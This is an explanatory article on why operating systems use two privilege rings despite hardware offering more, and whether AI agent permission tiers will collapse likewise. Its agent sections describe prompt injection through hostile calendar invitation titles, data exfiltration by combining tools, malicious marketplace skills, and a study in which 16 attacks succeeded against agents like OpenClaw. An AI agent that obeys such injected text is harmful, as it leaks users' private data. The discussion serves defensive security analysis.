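# Why operating systems settled on two privilege levels, and whether AI agent permissions will do the same

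## Privilege levels in operating systems and permission tiers in AI agents

A privilege level, or ring, is one of a set of ranked modes in which a processor runs code. Code at each level can do everything that code at lower levels can do, and more. Most operating systems, including Windows, Linux and macOS, use only two levels: kernel mode for the core of the system and user mode for ordinary programs. Many of the processors they run on offer more. Makers of AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools, now offer a similar ranking of permission tiers, such as read-only, ask first and full access. The middle tiers suit tools that deserve only partial trust. Few operating systems have used the processor's middle levels, and whether the middle tiers of agents will be used more widely is an open question.

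### Kernel mode, user mode and the system call

A text editor needs the disk to save a file, but direct control of the disk would give it far too much access. *The Kernel Abstraction*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a malicious program that could use such control to overwrite the operating system's code on disk, so that the machine would load the altered system the next time it started. The program could also read every other user's files.

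The processor therefore runs the editor in user mode, where the instructions that drive the disk do not work. If the editor issues one anyway, the processor raises an exception and the operating system will probably kill the program. The kernel, the core of the operating system, runs in kernel mode, where every instruction works. To get its file saved, the editor makes a system call, which is a request for the kernel to do one particular thing on a program's behalf. The steps, following Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau (2019), in *Mechanism*, run like this:

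1. The editor calls a library routine named write and gives it the memory address of the text.
2. The routine puts the number that stands for "write", together with the address and other details, where the kernel expects to find them. It then executes a special instruction, the trap.
3. The trap switches the processor into kernel mode and, in the same stroke, jumps to a place in the kernel's code that the kernel itself fixed when the machine started.
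4. The kernel checks that the number is valid, that the program may write to this file, and that the text lies in the program's own memory.
5. The kernel writes the text to the disk. A return instruction puts the processor back into user mode, and the editor carries on.

Steps 3 and 4 provide most of the protection. The editor can request a service by number but cannot choose where in the kernel to start running. If it could, it might jump to a point just after a permission check. The check on the memory address stops a program from supplying an address inside the kernel's memory, having the kernel copy that memory into a file, and then reading other programs' secrets from the file.

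Two privilege levels need very little hardware. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes a single "privileged state bit" that is on when the supervisor (the paper's word for the kernel) is running and off when a user's program is running. A user program can turn the bit on only through an instruction that also hands control to the supervisor at a planned entry point. More levels need more bits. The x86 processors in most PCs and servers have four levels, called rings, numbered from 0 (the most privileged) to 3, but software typically uses only 0 and 3.

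The same paper contains the standard statement of least privilege, the principle that each program and each user should have only the authority the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that this limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves investigators fewer programs to audit when somebody misuses a privilege. Two levels suit code that needs full authority or very little, but they serve code in between badly. The usual example is the device driver, the code that operates a printer or a video card. A printer driver needs to reach the printer, but it doesn't need to alter the memory of the video driver or the kernel. *Understanding User and Kernel Mode*, a post on the programming blog Coding Horror, says that with two rings in use it is "a bit unclear where device drivers should go".

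### Agents, harnesses, connectors and skills

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, choosing each action based on the results of earlier ones. The model only produces text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, carries out its tool calls and applies permission rules. Google Cloud's *What is an agent harness?* describes it as the layer that executes the tool and feeds the result back to the model. Cloudflare, which hosts agents, also lists building the prompt and handling approvals among a harness's usual duties.

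*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent handles a simple request. A user asks the agent to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet. The harness sends the model the request along with descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with the name of a weather tool and the arguments for it. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the list of messages and sends the whole list back to the model. The model's next reply may name the spreadsheet tool. This loop repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the loop reaches a step limit.

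No file changes until the harness acts on the model's text. The harness's role is therefore roughly that of the kernel when the editor saved its document. Pirch and colleagues compare the harness, which they call the runtime, to the kernel; tools to system calls; and the model to a user whom the system should not trust.

An agent's tool is a program with a defined set of arguments, such as one that writes a file, searches the web or runs a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Some tools come with the harness, and others come through a connector, a program that gives the agent tools for an outside service such as a calendar or a database. Connectors commonly follow the Model Context Protocol, an open-source standard for linking AI applications to other systems, whose term for a connector is "server". Model Context Protocol (2026) reported in July 2026 that its main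 developer kits were downloaded close to half a billion times a month.

A skill is a set of written instructions for reaching a goal with the available tools, sometimes packaged with its own programs. Pirch and colleagues warn against treating a skill as a fixed procedure. The harness puts the text in front of the model, but the tools the model then calls depend on the task, the model and whatever else is in the context, so the same skill can lead to different actions on different occasions. By the time of Pirch and colleagues' study, online marketplaces offered over a million skills.

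### Why a calendar connector is only semi-trusted

A semi-trusted tool is a tool, plugin or connector that needs more authority than untrusted content should have but less than the user has. For example, if a user asks an agent to find a free hour next week and book a meeting with a colleague, the calendar connector has to read the user's events and add one. Text on a web page that the agent opens should not be able to do either. The user can also delete the whole calendar, read the mail in the same account and run any program on the computer, none of which the connector needs to do.

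Even a user who chose to install a connector has reason not to trust it, because somebody else wrote it and third-party additions to agents have a poor record. Pirch and colleagues cite a February 2026 report in which VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, documented hundreds of malicious skills. A connector can attach labels to its tools that describe how they behave, but the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires a harness to treat those labels as untrusted unless they come from a server it already trusts.

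A trustworthy connector poses a different problem because it brings other people's text into the model's context. A stranger can send a calendar invitation whose title appears next to the user's own instructions, and current models cannot reliably tell the two apart. The harm a hostile title can do depends on which other tools are present. In a March post on tool labels, Model Context Protocol (2026) pointed out that users routinely combine tools from several servers, so the risk depends on the session as a whole. If only the calendar is connected, the sender can cause minor trouble there. If a tool that sends email is also connected, the sender has a way to get private data out.

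Refusing the connector would be safe, but the agent then couldn't book the meeting. Granting partial access is more sensible, and it is technically possible. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent standards, advises that a connector's access token reach only what its tools need, with separate paths for reading and writing. The protocol lets a server show each caller only the tools that the caller's credentials cover. It also recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a tool call. How many of these protections a user gets depends on the makers of the connector and the harness.

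### From an analogy to a test

The calendar connector, like the printer driver, needs one kind of access but may be able to get it only as part of a much broader grant. If agent permissions develop as operating system privileges did, users will end up giving such connectors nearly full access or none. This is a hypothesis, and testing it requires evidence from agents themselves, since the analogy with processors can only suggest what to look for.

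The analogy may fail in places. A system call reaches the kernel as a number and a few arguments, which the kernel can check against fixed rules, but a model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. Pirch and colleagues studied agents in the style of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that people run on their own machines. They found that in many of them the model's control loop, tools, memory and file access all share one trust domain, with nothing like the processor's mode switch to separate them. These differences make a middle tier harder to maintain in an agent. However, permission tiers are software settings, so a harness maker can add or repair one without waiting for a new chip.

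Testing the hypothesis requires a way to tell a working tier from an entry in a menu, and three counts do the job.

- **Declared tiers** are the ones a scheme lists in its documentation or settings.
- **Reachable tiers** are the ones that a subject, meaning a program, a tool or an agent session, can occupy in practice. Nanobot, a small open-source agent, has a sandbox (a confined space for running tools) that works only on Linux and is off by default. For a Nanobot user on a Mac, that confined tier is declared but not reachable.
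- **Effective tiers** are the reachable ones that differ in what they actually allow. Write *A*(*t*) for the set of actions that go through when a subject runs at tier *t*. Two reachable tiers *s* and *t* make one effective tier if *A*(*s*) = *A*(*t*).

A permission scheme has collapsed when it declares three or more tiers but has only two effective ones in use. Windows on an x86 processor is an example, because the hardware provides four levels and Windows uses two. An agent with read-only, ask-first and full-access settings would be another if its user approved every request, because ask-first would then allow everything that full access does.

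The sets contain what happens in practice, even if the written rules differ. A finding of collapse therefore applies only to particular users on a particular platform over some period, and the same product may have three working tiers in one company and two in another. Under a strict reading, one refusal in a thousand requests is enough to keep two tiers distinct. A more informative measure is how often the middle tier blocks an action and whether that action was worth blocking.

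### How a tier disappears

The clearest case of a lost tier is one that nobody uses. In a paper on a simplified version of its architecture, Intel proposed removing rings 1 and 2, which it described as "unused by modern software". It later dropped the whole proposal after comments from the industry, so its processors still have four rings. Counting what runs at each level is enough to detect this kind of loss.

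A tier can also merge into the one above it, when code that needs an intermediate level of authority receives full authority. Windows drivers are the standard example. Some can run in user mode, but many run in kernel mode, where all code shares one address space, as Microsoft's *User mode and kernel mode* explains. A kernel-mode driver that writes to the wrong address can corrupt the operating system's data, and one that crashes also crashes the whole system. This kind of merging shows up as a gap between what a component needs and what it can access. Pirch and colleagues found such gaps in three of the four agents they tested, OpenClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. In each, a skill could read a secret that another skill had left in a file and could overwrite the agent's long-term memory. A weather skill with that access is, in effect, at the same privilege level as the agent that runs it.

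A permission tier that allows the same things as its neighbour is hardest to notice when it keeps its own name and place in the settings. For example, a read-only tier might withhold the file-editing tool but let the agent run shell commands. The agent can then write to a file with a one-line command, so for files at least, the tier is equal to full access. Somebody has to try the forbidden actions to see which succeed, because the documentation will not reveal this.

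Pirch and colleagues tested 16 attacks, mostly under recommended default settings, and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. All 16 worked against OpenClaw, which has a written threat model and some enforcement of its policies. Seven worked against IronClaw, a security-focused rival; five failed, and four did not apply because IronClaw lacked the relevant features. The attacks tested individual protections, not ranked tiers, so the results don't measure how many tiers work in either agent. But they are a reason not to infer that number from how many tiers are declared.

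## How protection rings work and which systems used the middle ones

The operating system Multics defined eight privilege levels, and its designers had uses in mind for the whole range. MIT developed it with Honeywell and, until 1969, Bell Telephone Laboratories, as a prototype "computer utility", a central machine that many customers would share. Those customers needed to keep their work separate but also wanted to build on one another's programs. Schroeder and Saltzer's *A Hardware Architecture for Implementing Protection Rings* (1972) describes processor hardware that would let them do both.

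### Ring brackets and gates in Multics

Multics divides memory into segments. A segment typically holds one program or one body of data, and it is the smallest unit the system can protect separately. Each user has a process that acts on the user's behalf, and each process has a table with one descriptor for every segment it can reach. The processor already has to read the descriptor at every access to locate the segment in memory, so checking permissions at the same time adds little work.

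The rings run from 0, the most privileged, to 7. A register in the processor holds the ring in which the process is currently running. Each descriptor has flags that switch reading, writing and executing on or off, and three ring numbers, R1 ≤ R2 ≤ R3, that set how far each permission extends. These ranges are the segment's ring brackets:

- **Write bracket:** rings 0 to R1.
- **Read bracket:** rings 0 to R2.
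- **Execute bracket:** rings R1 to R2.
- **Gate extension:** rings R2 + 1 to R3. Code in these rings may call the segment, but only at a gate.

A gate is a location where a segment accepts calls from less privileged rings. A segment's gates are all at its beginning, so the descriptor only needs to record their number. A process gains authority when it moves inward, and the gate ensures that the inner program controls how the process uses that authority. Any procedure may move outward, because doing so only gives up authority.

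The execute bracket has a lower limit as well as an upper one. A program with R1 = R2 = 4 cannot run in ring 0, so the supervisor cannot jump into a user's program by mistake and run it with full authority. Because R1 is also the upper limit of the write bracket, a segment can be both writable and executable in at most one ring, which prevents a common error.

The ring numbers come from the segment's access control list, which names the users who may use it. The same segment can therefore have different brackets for different users. Multics used this to let only system administrators' processes call the gate that registered new users.

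### A call from ring 4 to ring 3

Suppose that Alice owns a sensitive database and will let Bob search it only through a program of hers that logs every request. Schroeder and Saltzer use a case like this to explain why two levels are not enough. Alice's program needs more access than Bob's code has, but she has no business putting it in the supervisor. In Bob's process, the segments might have these settings:

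| Segment | Flags | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's search program (two gates) | read, execute | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Alice's database | read, write | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bob's working data | read, write | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Bob's own program runs in ring 4. It cannot read the database directly, because the database's read bracket ends at ring 3. It has to call the search program:

1. Bob's program writes a list of arguments in its working data. The list holds the address of the name to look up and the address of a buffer for the answer. The program then loads the address of the list into a pointer register, which also holds a ring number. The hardware never lets that number fall below the current ring, so it is at least 4.
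2. The program calls location 0 of the search program. The processor finds that ring 4 is outside the execute bracket (3 to 3) but inside the gate extension (4 to 5), and that location 0 is one of the two gates. It allows the call. A call to location 50 would fail, and so would a call from ring 6.
3. The processor changes the current ring to 3 and works out from that number which stack to use. Each ring has its own stack, so the search program does not have to rely on a stack address that Bob supplied.
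4. The search program logs the request and reads the database, which ring 3 permits. It then writes the answer to Bob's buffer by way of the argument list. The processor checks this write as if it came from ring 4, which may write to Bob's data.
5. The search program returns through a pointer that still holds Bob's ring number. The processor goes back to ring 4.

The check in step 4 stops Bob from misusing the program's authority. He could pass an address inside Alice's database as his "buffer" and hope that the search program would overwrite her records. The search program is entitled to write there, but Bob isn't. For each access made through an argument list, the processor therefore computes an effective ring:

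effective ring = max(current ring, ring in the pointer, ring in the list entry, R1 of the segment holding the list)

In this case the result is max(3, 4, 4, 4) = 4. The database accepts writes only from rings 0 to 3, so the attempt fails. Putting a false 0 in the list entry doesn't help Bob, because the list is in a segment that ring 4 can write to, and the segment's R1 keeps the result at 4. The Multics processor did this check itself, whereas the kernel's code had to check the address it received when the text editor saved its file.

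Calls to a less privileged ring are harder to support. If a ring 3 program calls one in ring 4, the ring 4 program may be unable to read the arguments it receives, and the return needs a temporary gate that disappears after use. Schroeder and Saltzer found no simple hardware for this and left the supervisor to handle these calls.

### What Multics kept in its rings

Ring 0 held the basic operations of access control, input and output, and the sharing of memory and processor time. Ring 1 held the rest of the supervisor, such as accounting and the code that directs file searches. Programmers could change ring 1 without recertifying ring 0. Rings 2 and 3 were for subsystems that users could offer to one another without the system's managers auditing them. Ordinary programs ran in ring 4.

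The outer rings let users protect themselves from the programs they ran, including their own. A user could debug a program or run a borrowed one in ring 5, with access to only the segments it needed. Rings 6 and 7 had no access to the supervisor's gates. Schroeder and Saltzer suggest running students' programs in ring 6 while a grading program monitors them from ring 4.

Actual use lagged well behind this plan. The first Multics machine, the Honeywell 645, had hardware for only two modes, so each ring crossing trapped to supervisor software. The builders started with two supervisor rings and one user ring, and temporarily merged the two supervisor rings while they tuned the crossing code. Schroeder and Saltzer reported that by the early 1970s, use of more than two rings in a computation was "just beginning to be exploited". They expected the new processor to change this, because a call to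 an inner ring would use the same instructions as any other call.

Slow crossings also affected which code received full privilege. In the package that ran typewriter terminals, the only functions that needed protection were copying data in and out of shared buffers and starting the transfer. The designers put the whole package in ring 0, including the code that converted characters, because they expected calls into the supervisor to be slow.

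Because rings are ranked, two subsystems that distrust each other cannot both be safe in one process, and faster hardware could not change that. If they share a ring, each can reach the other's data. The Multics System-Programmers' Manual (1967) states that "you must trust the segments in your own ring." If they are in different rings, the inner one can reach the outer one's data. Multics therefore allowed each ring of a process to protect only one subsystem at a time, although ring 3 could hold Alice's database program in one process and somebody else's compiler in another.

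Multics used rings until its last installation shut down in 2000. By then, most personal computers had a smaller version of the ring system.

### Four levels on x86

Intel introduced four rings with the 80286 processor in 1982 and kept them in the 80386, its first 32-bit x86 chip. The current privilege level, or CPL, is the ring in which code is running. Each segment has a descriptor privilege level, or DPL, which marks how privileged code must be to use it. A third number, the requestor's privilege level or RPL, travels with a reference to a segment and can record who asked for the access. For data, the processor applies one test:

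max(CPL, RPL) ≤ DPL

Code in ring 1 can therefore use a data segment with a DPL of 2 for its own purposes. If it is acting for a caller in ring 3 and the reference has an RPL of 3, the processor blocks the access because 3 is greater than 2. This is a simpler version of the Multics effective ring, and it leaves more of the checking to the programmer. Intel's 80386 manual explains in *Segment-Level Protection* that the processor copies a caller's arguments to the inner ring's stack but does not check their values. The called procedure must check them using special instructions that test a pointer against the caller's privilege level.

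To enter a more privileged ring, a program goes through a call gate, a descriptor that holds one entry point and its own DPL. The caller must satisfy max(CPL, RPL) ≤ DPL of the gate, and the target code must be at least as privileged as the caller. An operating system can use call gates to arrange its services in layers. For example, if applications run in ring 3, file services in ring 1 and the kernel in ring 0, a gate with a DPL of 3 lets applications call the file services. A gate with a DPL of 1 lets the file services call the kernel but blocks applications, because their level of 3 is greater than 1.

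Programs on x86 can operate a device by reading and writing numbered ports. A separate setting, the I/O privilege level (IOPL), controls which rings may do this. It is a field in the processor's flags register that holds a ring number, and code may use the port instructions only if its CPL is no greater than that number. The same rule applies to the instructions that turn interrupts (signals from devices that need attention) on and off. Only code in ring 0 can change the IOPL. If the IOPL is 2, code in ring 2 can operate devices but still cannot run the instructions that control memory protection, which work only in ring 0.

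The 80286 could give a ring access to all the I/O ports or none of them. The 80386 added a map with one bit per port. *Input/Output Processing*, part of IBM's OS/2 documentation, describes the map as a way to assign particular ports to particular tasks.

Intel suggested using ring 0 for the kernel and ring 1 for operating system services that are less critical and change more often, such as device drivers. Ring 2 would be for companies that built computers around the chip. Their software would be protected from the customer's programs in ring 3, and the operating system would be protected from both. Under this plan, the printer driver would have run in ring 1, but its ring number alone would not have separated it from a video driver in the same ring. Intel told designers who wanted only two levels to use rings 0 and 3.

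The 80386 added paging, which protects memory in small fixed blocks called pages, but a page has only two privilege settings. Every ring can access "user" pages, and rings 0, 1 and 2 can all access "supervisor" pages. This undercut the plan, because only segments can keep ring 1 out of ring 0's memory.

### Ring 2 in OS/2

OS/2, which Microsoft and IBM wrote for the 80286, used ring 2 for a narrow purpose, which was to let some programs, especially graphics programs, control hardware directly when going through the kernel was too slow. Letwin (1988) gives the designers' reasoning in *Inside OS2*. Almost every program used the display, directly or indirectly, and the 80286 could not open the display's ports without opening all the others. Giving ring 3 port access would therefore have left the ports effectively unprotected.

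The designers therefore set the IOPL to 2 and let a programmer mark the hardware routines in an application to run in ring 2, while the rest of the application stayed in ring 3. Duncan, in *WRITING OS/2 APPLICATIONS WITH I/O PRIVILEGES* (1988), illustrates this with a short program that displays the contents of the first 256 ports. When OS/2 loaded the program, it created a call gate for each marked routine. Calling one switched the processor to ring 2 and a new stack, copied the arguments, and ran the routine. The return instruction restored ring 3. If the programmer forgot to mark a routine, OS/2 created no gate for it, so the routine ran in ring 3 and the processor stopped it at its first port instruction.

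Ring 2 suited some jobs exactly, such as reading the small battery-powered memory where a PC keeps its settings. A program has to select a byte through one port and read it through another, with interrupts off in between so that nothing changes the selection. EDM2's *OS/2 Device Drivers Information*, from an online archive for OS/2 programmers, says that some 16-bit libraries also ran in ring 2. OS/2 did not use ring 1.

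Code in ring 2 could not call the operating system. Letwin says that supporting such calls would have added significant overhead, and that the ban discouraged "lazy programmers" from marking a whole application as ring 2 instead of separating out the hardware routines. The designers expected programmers to take more privilege than they needed unless doing so had a drawback.

The arrangement was sound protection against mistakes, since a bug could reach the ports only while a ring 2 routine was running, but it offered little protection against malicious code. Duncan pointed out that a virus could pose as a free utility and use ring 2 to take over the disk controller and overwrite the disk's directories. The computer's owner could guard against this by putting IOPL=NO in the configuration file, but OS/2 would then refuse to load any program that had ring 2 code, including legitimate graphics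 programs that used it.

Letwin expected ring 2 to disappear. He thought a future version of OS/2 for the 80386 would use the port map to open only the ports a program had requested, and would run the marked routines in ring 3. That would have replaced a middle ring with a more precise permission, but it did not happen. In *Doing Port I/O*, Pike found that the gates from ring 3 to ring 2 still worked in the later 32-bit system, where they remained for 16-bit code. IBM had by then restricted them to library files, so a program could no longer hide its hardware access inside a single executable.

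Windows NT, Microsoft's next operating system, could run many OS/2 programs but did not give their routines full ring 2 privileges. According to Microsoft's *OS/2 Compatibility*, when a routine used the instruction that turns interrupts off, NT imitated it by suspending every other OS/2 program until the routine turned interrupts back on. If a routine tried to use a port, NT ended the program.

### Data General, Xen and two borrowed modes

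Data General's Eclipse MV minicomputers had eight rings, and their operating system, AOS/VS, used more rings than most systems did. The kernel ran in ring 0 and kept its address translation tables in ring 1. Ring 2 was reserved. Ring 3 of every process held a component called the Agent, which checked much of what a program passed in a system call before the kernel acted on it. Data General put products such as its INFOS II database in ring 4, and ordinary programs ran in ring 7.

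Rings 5 and 6 were open to customers, who rarely used them. The exceptions were large pieces of software such as the Oracle database and a Unix environment called MV/UX, which both used ring 5. A database suits a middle ring well because it has to protect its files from the programs that query it but doesn't need to control the machine. Few customers wrote software of that kind. The arrangement ended when Data General replaced this hardware with its AViiON machines and moved to a version of Unix.

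Xen, a hypervisor released in 2003, used ring 1 for a different purpose. A hypervisor lets several operating systems share one computer. Xen needed to run in ring 0, but the guest operating systems were written to run there too. On 32-bit x86, Xen's developers changed the guest kernels to run in ring 1 and left their applications in ring 3. This protected Xen from the guest kernels and each guest kernel from its applications. Page-level protection could not separate ring 1 from ring 0, so Xen used segment limits to keep guests out of its memory.

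That solution failed on 64-bit x86 because AMD's design dropped the limit checks on segments. Xen moved guest kernels to ring 3 alongside their applications and gave kernels and applications separate page tables, which determine what memory a program can access. Xen had to switch tables whenever an application called its kernel. The guest kernel still had intermediate authority, but software now enforced it. Hardware support for virtualization later made this arrangement unnecessary for most guests.

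Two versions of Unix used a middle mode for reasons that had little to do with trust. The PDP-11, a minicomputer from Digital Equipment Corporation, had three modes, each with its own small address space. According to *Unix use of VAX protection modes* (2026), a discussion among Unix veterans, 2.11BSD moved its networking code into the middle mode to get more address space. In the same discussion, Losh (2026) recalls that Silicon Graphics used the middle mode of its MIPS processors for graphics. Any program could call the code in that mode, which controlled access to the display hardware. This avoided the overhead of sending every request through the usual graphics protocol.

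### How OpenVMS kept four modes

Digital's VAX computers had four modes: kernel, executive, supervisor and user. Unix on the VAX used only kernel and user modes. Digital's own operating system, VMS (later renamed OpenVMS), used all four and still does.

*Unix use of VAX protection modes* (Winalski, 2026) describes what runs in each of the VAX's four modes. Kernel mode holds the core of the system, including the device drivers. Executive mode holds Record Management Services, the main way programs read and write files. Supervisor mode holds the command interpreter, which reads what the user types. Everything else runs in user mode. Each mode has its own stack, according to *DEC VAX System Calls* (Smotherman, 2004).

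VMS uses supervisor mode to protect its command interpreter, which stays in the process's memory while the user's program runs in the same process. If both ran in user mode, a faulty program could overwrite the interpreter and the user would lose the session. Because the interpreter runs in the more privileged supervisor mode, the program can crash and the user gets the prompt back. Unix gets a similar result with two modes by running its command interpreter, the shell, in a separate process.

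A program enters a more privileged mode with a "change mode" instruction. The instructions for kernel and executive mode each take a number that selects a routine from a table of system services. *Writing VMS Privileged Code* reports that the equivalent instruction for supervisor mode saw little use. Code usually entered supervisor mode on the way out from a more privileged mode, and the mode served mainly as a protected place for one component.

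The boundary between executive and kernel mode is weaker than the ranking suggests. Code in executive mode can switch to kernel mode without the special privilege that a user's program would need. A bug in the file services cannot easily damage the kernel's data by accident, but an attacker who takes control of those services can switch to kernel mode, so the two modes are close to a single tier against hostile code.

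Keeping the four modes was easy at first, because Digital made both the computers and the operating system. When it designed the Alpha processor to replace the VAX, it included four modes because OpenVMS depended on them, though it dropped the rarely used instruction for entering supervisor mode. PALcode, a layer of low-level code supplied with the chip, reproduced other VAX features that OpenVMS relied on, such as software interrupts. OpenVMS next moved to Intel's Itanium, whose memory protection also distinguished four privilege levels.

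OpenVMS kept its four modes when VMS Software, the company that now develops it, moved it to 64-bit x86, a port completed for general use in 2022. These processors still have four rings, but their pages distinguish only two levels, and segments can no longer separate the others. VMS Software therefore separates the modes in software by giving each its own page tables, so a page can be visible in executive mode and absent in user mode. The system has to switch tables when it changes modes, which the VAX did not require.

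VMS Software accepted this drawback because OpenVMS and its customers' programs were written for four modes. Removing two of them would have meant rewriting the file services, the command interpreter and any customer software that relied on the boundaries between modes.

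## Why most systems stopped at kernel and user

The developers of Windows, Linux and macOS had no old code that depended on four modes, so they were free to choose how many privilege levels to use. They chose two, even on processors that offered more. The usual explanation is portability, because an operating system meant for many kinds of processor can rely only on features they all provide. This explains Windows NT well but not some other systems. The x86 memory hardware, the time taken to switch between levels and the limits of any ranking of privilege were also reasons not to use the middle levels.

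### Portability

Microsoft designed Windows NT to run on several processor families. Solomon (1998), in *Inside Windows NT*, explains that NT used only rings 0 and 3 on x86 so that the same source code would work on RISC processors, simpler designs that competed with Intel's in the 1990s. He writes that all the mainstream RISC processors had only two privilege levels. Roman, in *Windows Architecture*, also attributes the choice to compatibility with non-Intel systems. *Chapter 1. Concepts and tools* of O'Reilly's later *Windows Internals, Part 1*, which covers Windows 10, lists ARM as a current two-level design and MIPS and Alpha as past ones.

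The hardware was more varied than these accounts suggest. Digital gave the Alpha four modes to support OpenVMS, although the low-level code supplied for NT offered only two. Silicon Graphics used a third mode on its MIPS processors. ARM now has further levels, but they are for hypervisors and firmware. These processors did not share a middle level with the same privileges.

If Microsoft had put NT's file services in ring 1 on x86, it would have had to run them at a different privilege level on PowerPC, which had no such ring. Its programmers could have maintained two designs with different boundaries or run the services in kernel mode everywhere. The second option is much less work, and it leaves ring 1 with no purpose on x86.

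As Unix spread to new machines, it kept to two modes even when the hardware offered more. *user supervisor NT*, a university course page, says that Unix had traditionally dealt only with user and supervisor modes, so on x86 it uses levels 3 and 0. On the VAX, it used only two of the four modes. How-To Geek's *Why Do x86 CPUs Only Use Two Out of Four "Rings"?* says Unix showed later designers that portability was possible and worth having.

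Some systems that didn't need to be portable also stopped at two levels. Windows 95 and 98 ran only on Intel-compatible processors and used only rings 0 and 3. Linux used the same two rings when it began in 1991 as a system for the 80386 alone. Its developers were following Unix, which was already portable, so portability may have influenced them indirectly.

Habit cannot explain why NT used only two levels, however. As How-To Geek points out, David Cutler and several of his colleagues had designed VMS, which had four modes, before Microsoft hired them. Solomon adds that NT started as a replacement for OS/2 version 2, so the team also knew a system that used ring 2. They had seen middle levels in use and chose not to use them in NT.

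### What ring 1 can read

On x86, a middle ring also gives less protection than you might expect from its number. Pages have only two privilege levels, according to the chapter *Protection* in Intel's processor manual. A single user/supervisor bit sets each page's level, and ring 1 counts as supervisor.

Suppose a 32-bit system keeps its kernel in the top 64 megabytes of a 4-gigabyte address space, starting at hexadecimal address FC000000. A printer driver running in ring 1 tries to read kernel data at FC001000. The processor checks the segment before the page, so the result depends on how the system has set up its segments.

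Most 32-bit systems used a flat layout, in which every segment starts at address 0 and covers all 4 gigabytes. The driver's read then goes like this:

1. The driver uses its own data segment, which has a descriptor privilege level (DPL) of 1. Ring 1 code may use it, and FC001000 is within its limit, so the segment check passes.
2. The processor looks up the page and finds that it is a supervisor page. The driver's current level is 1, which counts as supervisor, so the page check passes too.
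3. The driver gets the kernel's data. If the page is writable, the driver can also change it.

The driver cannot load the kernel's data segment, which has a descriptor privilege level of 0, but it can still access the kernel's data because its own segment covers the same addresses.

The system can close the gap by shortening the driver's segment so that it ends at FBFFFFFF. The read then fails at step 1, before the processor checks the page. The system must also shorten the applications' segments, because they have a DPL of 3 and ring 1 code may load them. The page check keeps an application in ring 3 out of supervisor pages even if its segment is full-length, but it lets the driver through when the driver uses the same segment. The system must also prevent the driver from writing to the table of segment descriptors, or the driver could lengthen a segment again.

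This remedy doesn't work in 64-bit mode, because the processor treats the starting address of ordinary code and data segments as 0 and ignores their limits. A code segment still sets the current ring, so a system can run code in ring 1, where the processor still blocks privileged instructions.

| Ring 1 code tries to | 32-bit, flat segments | 32-bit, shortened segments | 64-bit mode |
|---|---|---|---|
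| run a privileged instruction | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| read an application's page | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| read a kernel page | allowed | blocked | allowed |

With flat segments or in 64-bit mode, ring 1 still catches some mistakes, such as a driver that tries to halt the machine. But it does not stop an attacker, who can overwrite an address that the kernel will later jump to and so run code of their choice in ring 0. This is probably what *Chapter 1. Concepts and tools* means when it says that the other rings do not provide the same guarantees as the separation between rings 0 and 3.

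32-bit x86 had segment limits for nearly twenty years before 64-bit mode removed them, so the page bit alone did not rule out a protected ring 1. But few other processors had such segments, so a portable system had good reason not to rely on them. Solomon describes NT's address space as flat. Portable systems therefore had two reasons not to use the middle rings. Other processors lacked them, and they offered little protection in flat memory.

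A system can still separate the levels with page tables, as OpenVMS does on x86, but switching tables makes each crossing slower.

### The cost of crossing

John Ousterhout in 1990 and Jochen Liedtke in 1995 published measurements of how long a program takes to enter the kernel and return. The usual test is getpid, a Unix system call that only reports a process's number, so nearly all of its time is spent entering and leaving the kernel. On most machines of the period, it took 1,000 to 1,500 processor cycles. The processor needed only about 110 of these to switch privilege levels, roughly 70 to enter the kernel and 40 to leave. The rest was kernel software overhead. Liedtke's small kernel, L3, cut the total to about 150.

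A middle ring adds crossings whenever its code depends on the kernel. If a file service in ring 1 has to call the kernel five times to answer one request, the request takes six round trips, where a service inside the kernel would need one. If each round trip takes as long as getpid did, the total is 6,000 to 9,000 cycles instead of 1,000 to 1,500. At L3's speed, it is 900 cycles instead of 150.

Designers tried to avoid even the crossings that two levels require. Schroeder and Saltzer observed that many systems ran complex file searches entirely inside the supervisor, because a search makes many file accesses and the designers assumed that a protected call for each would be slow. In Windows NT 4.0, Roman notes, Microsoft moved the code that draws windows and handles the mouse and keyboard from user mode into kernel mode. Linux instead handles a few simple requests in user mode. It gives each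 process a small library that can read the time from data the kernel supplies, without entering the kernel.

Slow crossings explain why developers move code into the kernel, but not why systems stopped at two levels, because crossing any boundary takes time, including the one between kernel and user that almost everybody kept. Crossings also didn't have to be slow. Schroeder and Saltzer expected their ring hardware to add very little to a processor's cost or running time, and most of the delay that Liedtke analysed came from software. Designers kept the kernel boundary because it protected users from one another and the machine from its users. A second boundary had to offer a comparable benefit to justify the added delay.

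Some programmers also objected that more rings would make an operating system too complex. In 2007, a developer named Greg disputed this in *Two Rings Good, Four Rings Bad*, replying to Davis (2007) on a forum for Windows driver writers. He wrote that VMS had used four rings on the VAX without major trouble over device drivers or passing data between rings. This is one person's recollection, but the long life of VMS supports it and suggests that a team with a use for four levels can manage them.

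### Wilkes's verdict and the limits of a ranking

Maurice Wilkes, who led the building of EDSAC, one of the first stored-program computers, concluded in 1994 that rings "did not closely match the requirements of the system programmer" and offered little or no improvement on two modes. He wrote that hardware could implement rings efficiently, but he saw little else in their favor.

Wilkes based his judgement on experience and offered no measurements. A case from the Multics project shows what he meant. *Cooperation of Mutually Suspicious Subsystems in a Computer Utility* (Schroeder, 1972) describes a hypothetical consulting firm that has spent heavily on a model of a large city's traffic. A planning board wants to run the model on its confidential plans for new expressways. The firm wants to keep its survey data and algorithms hidden from the board, and it needs a reliable record of use for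 billing. The board does not want the firm to see its routes and costs, beyond the figures it submits for each run.

Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, provides a way to write this down. His access matrix has a row for each domain, meaning a set of rights that code can run with, and a column for each object that needs protection. Each cell lists what the domain may do to the object. For the traffic study, part of the matrix might look like this:

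| | Firm's survey data | Firm's billing log | Board's route plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's model | read | write | nothing |
| Board's program | nothing | nothing | read, write |

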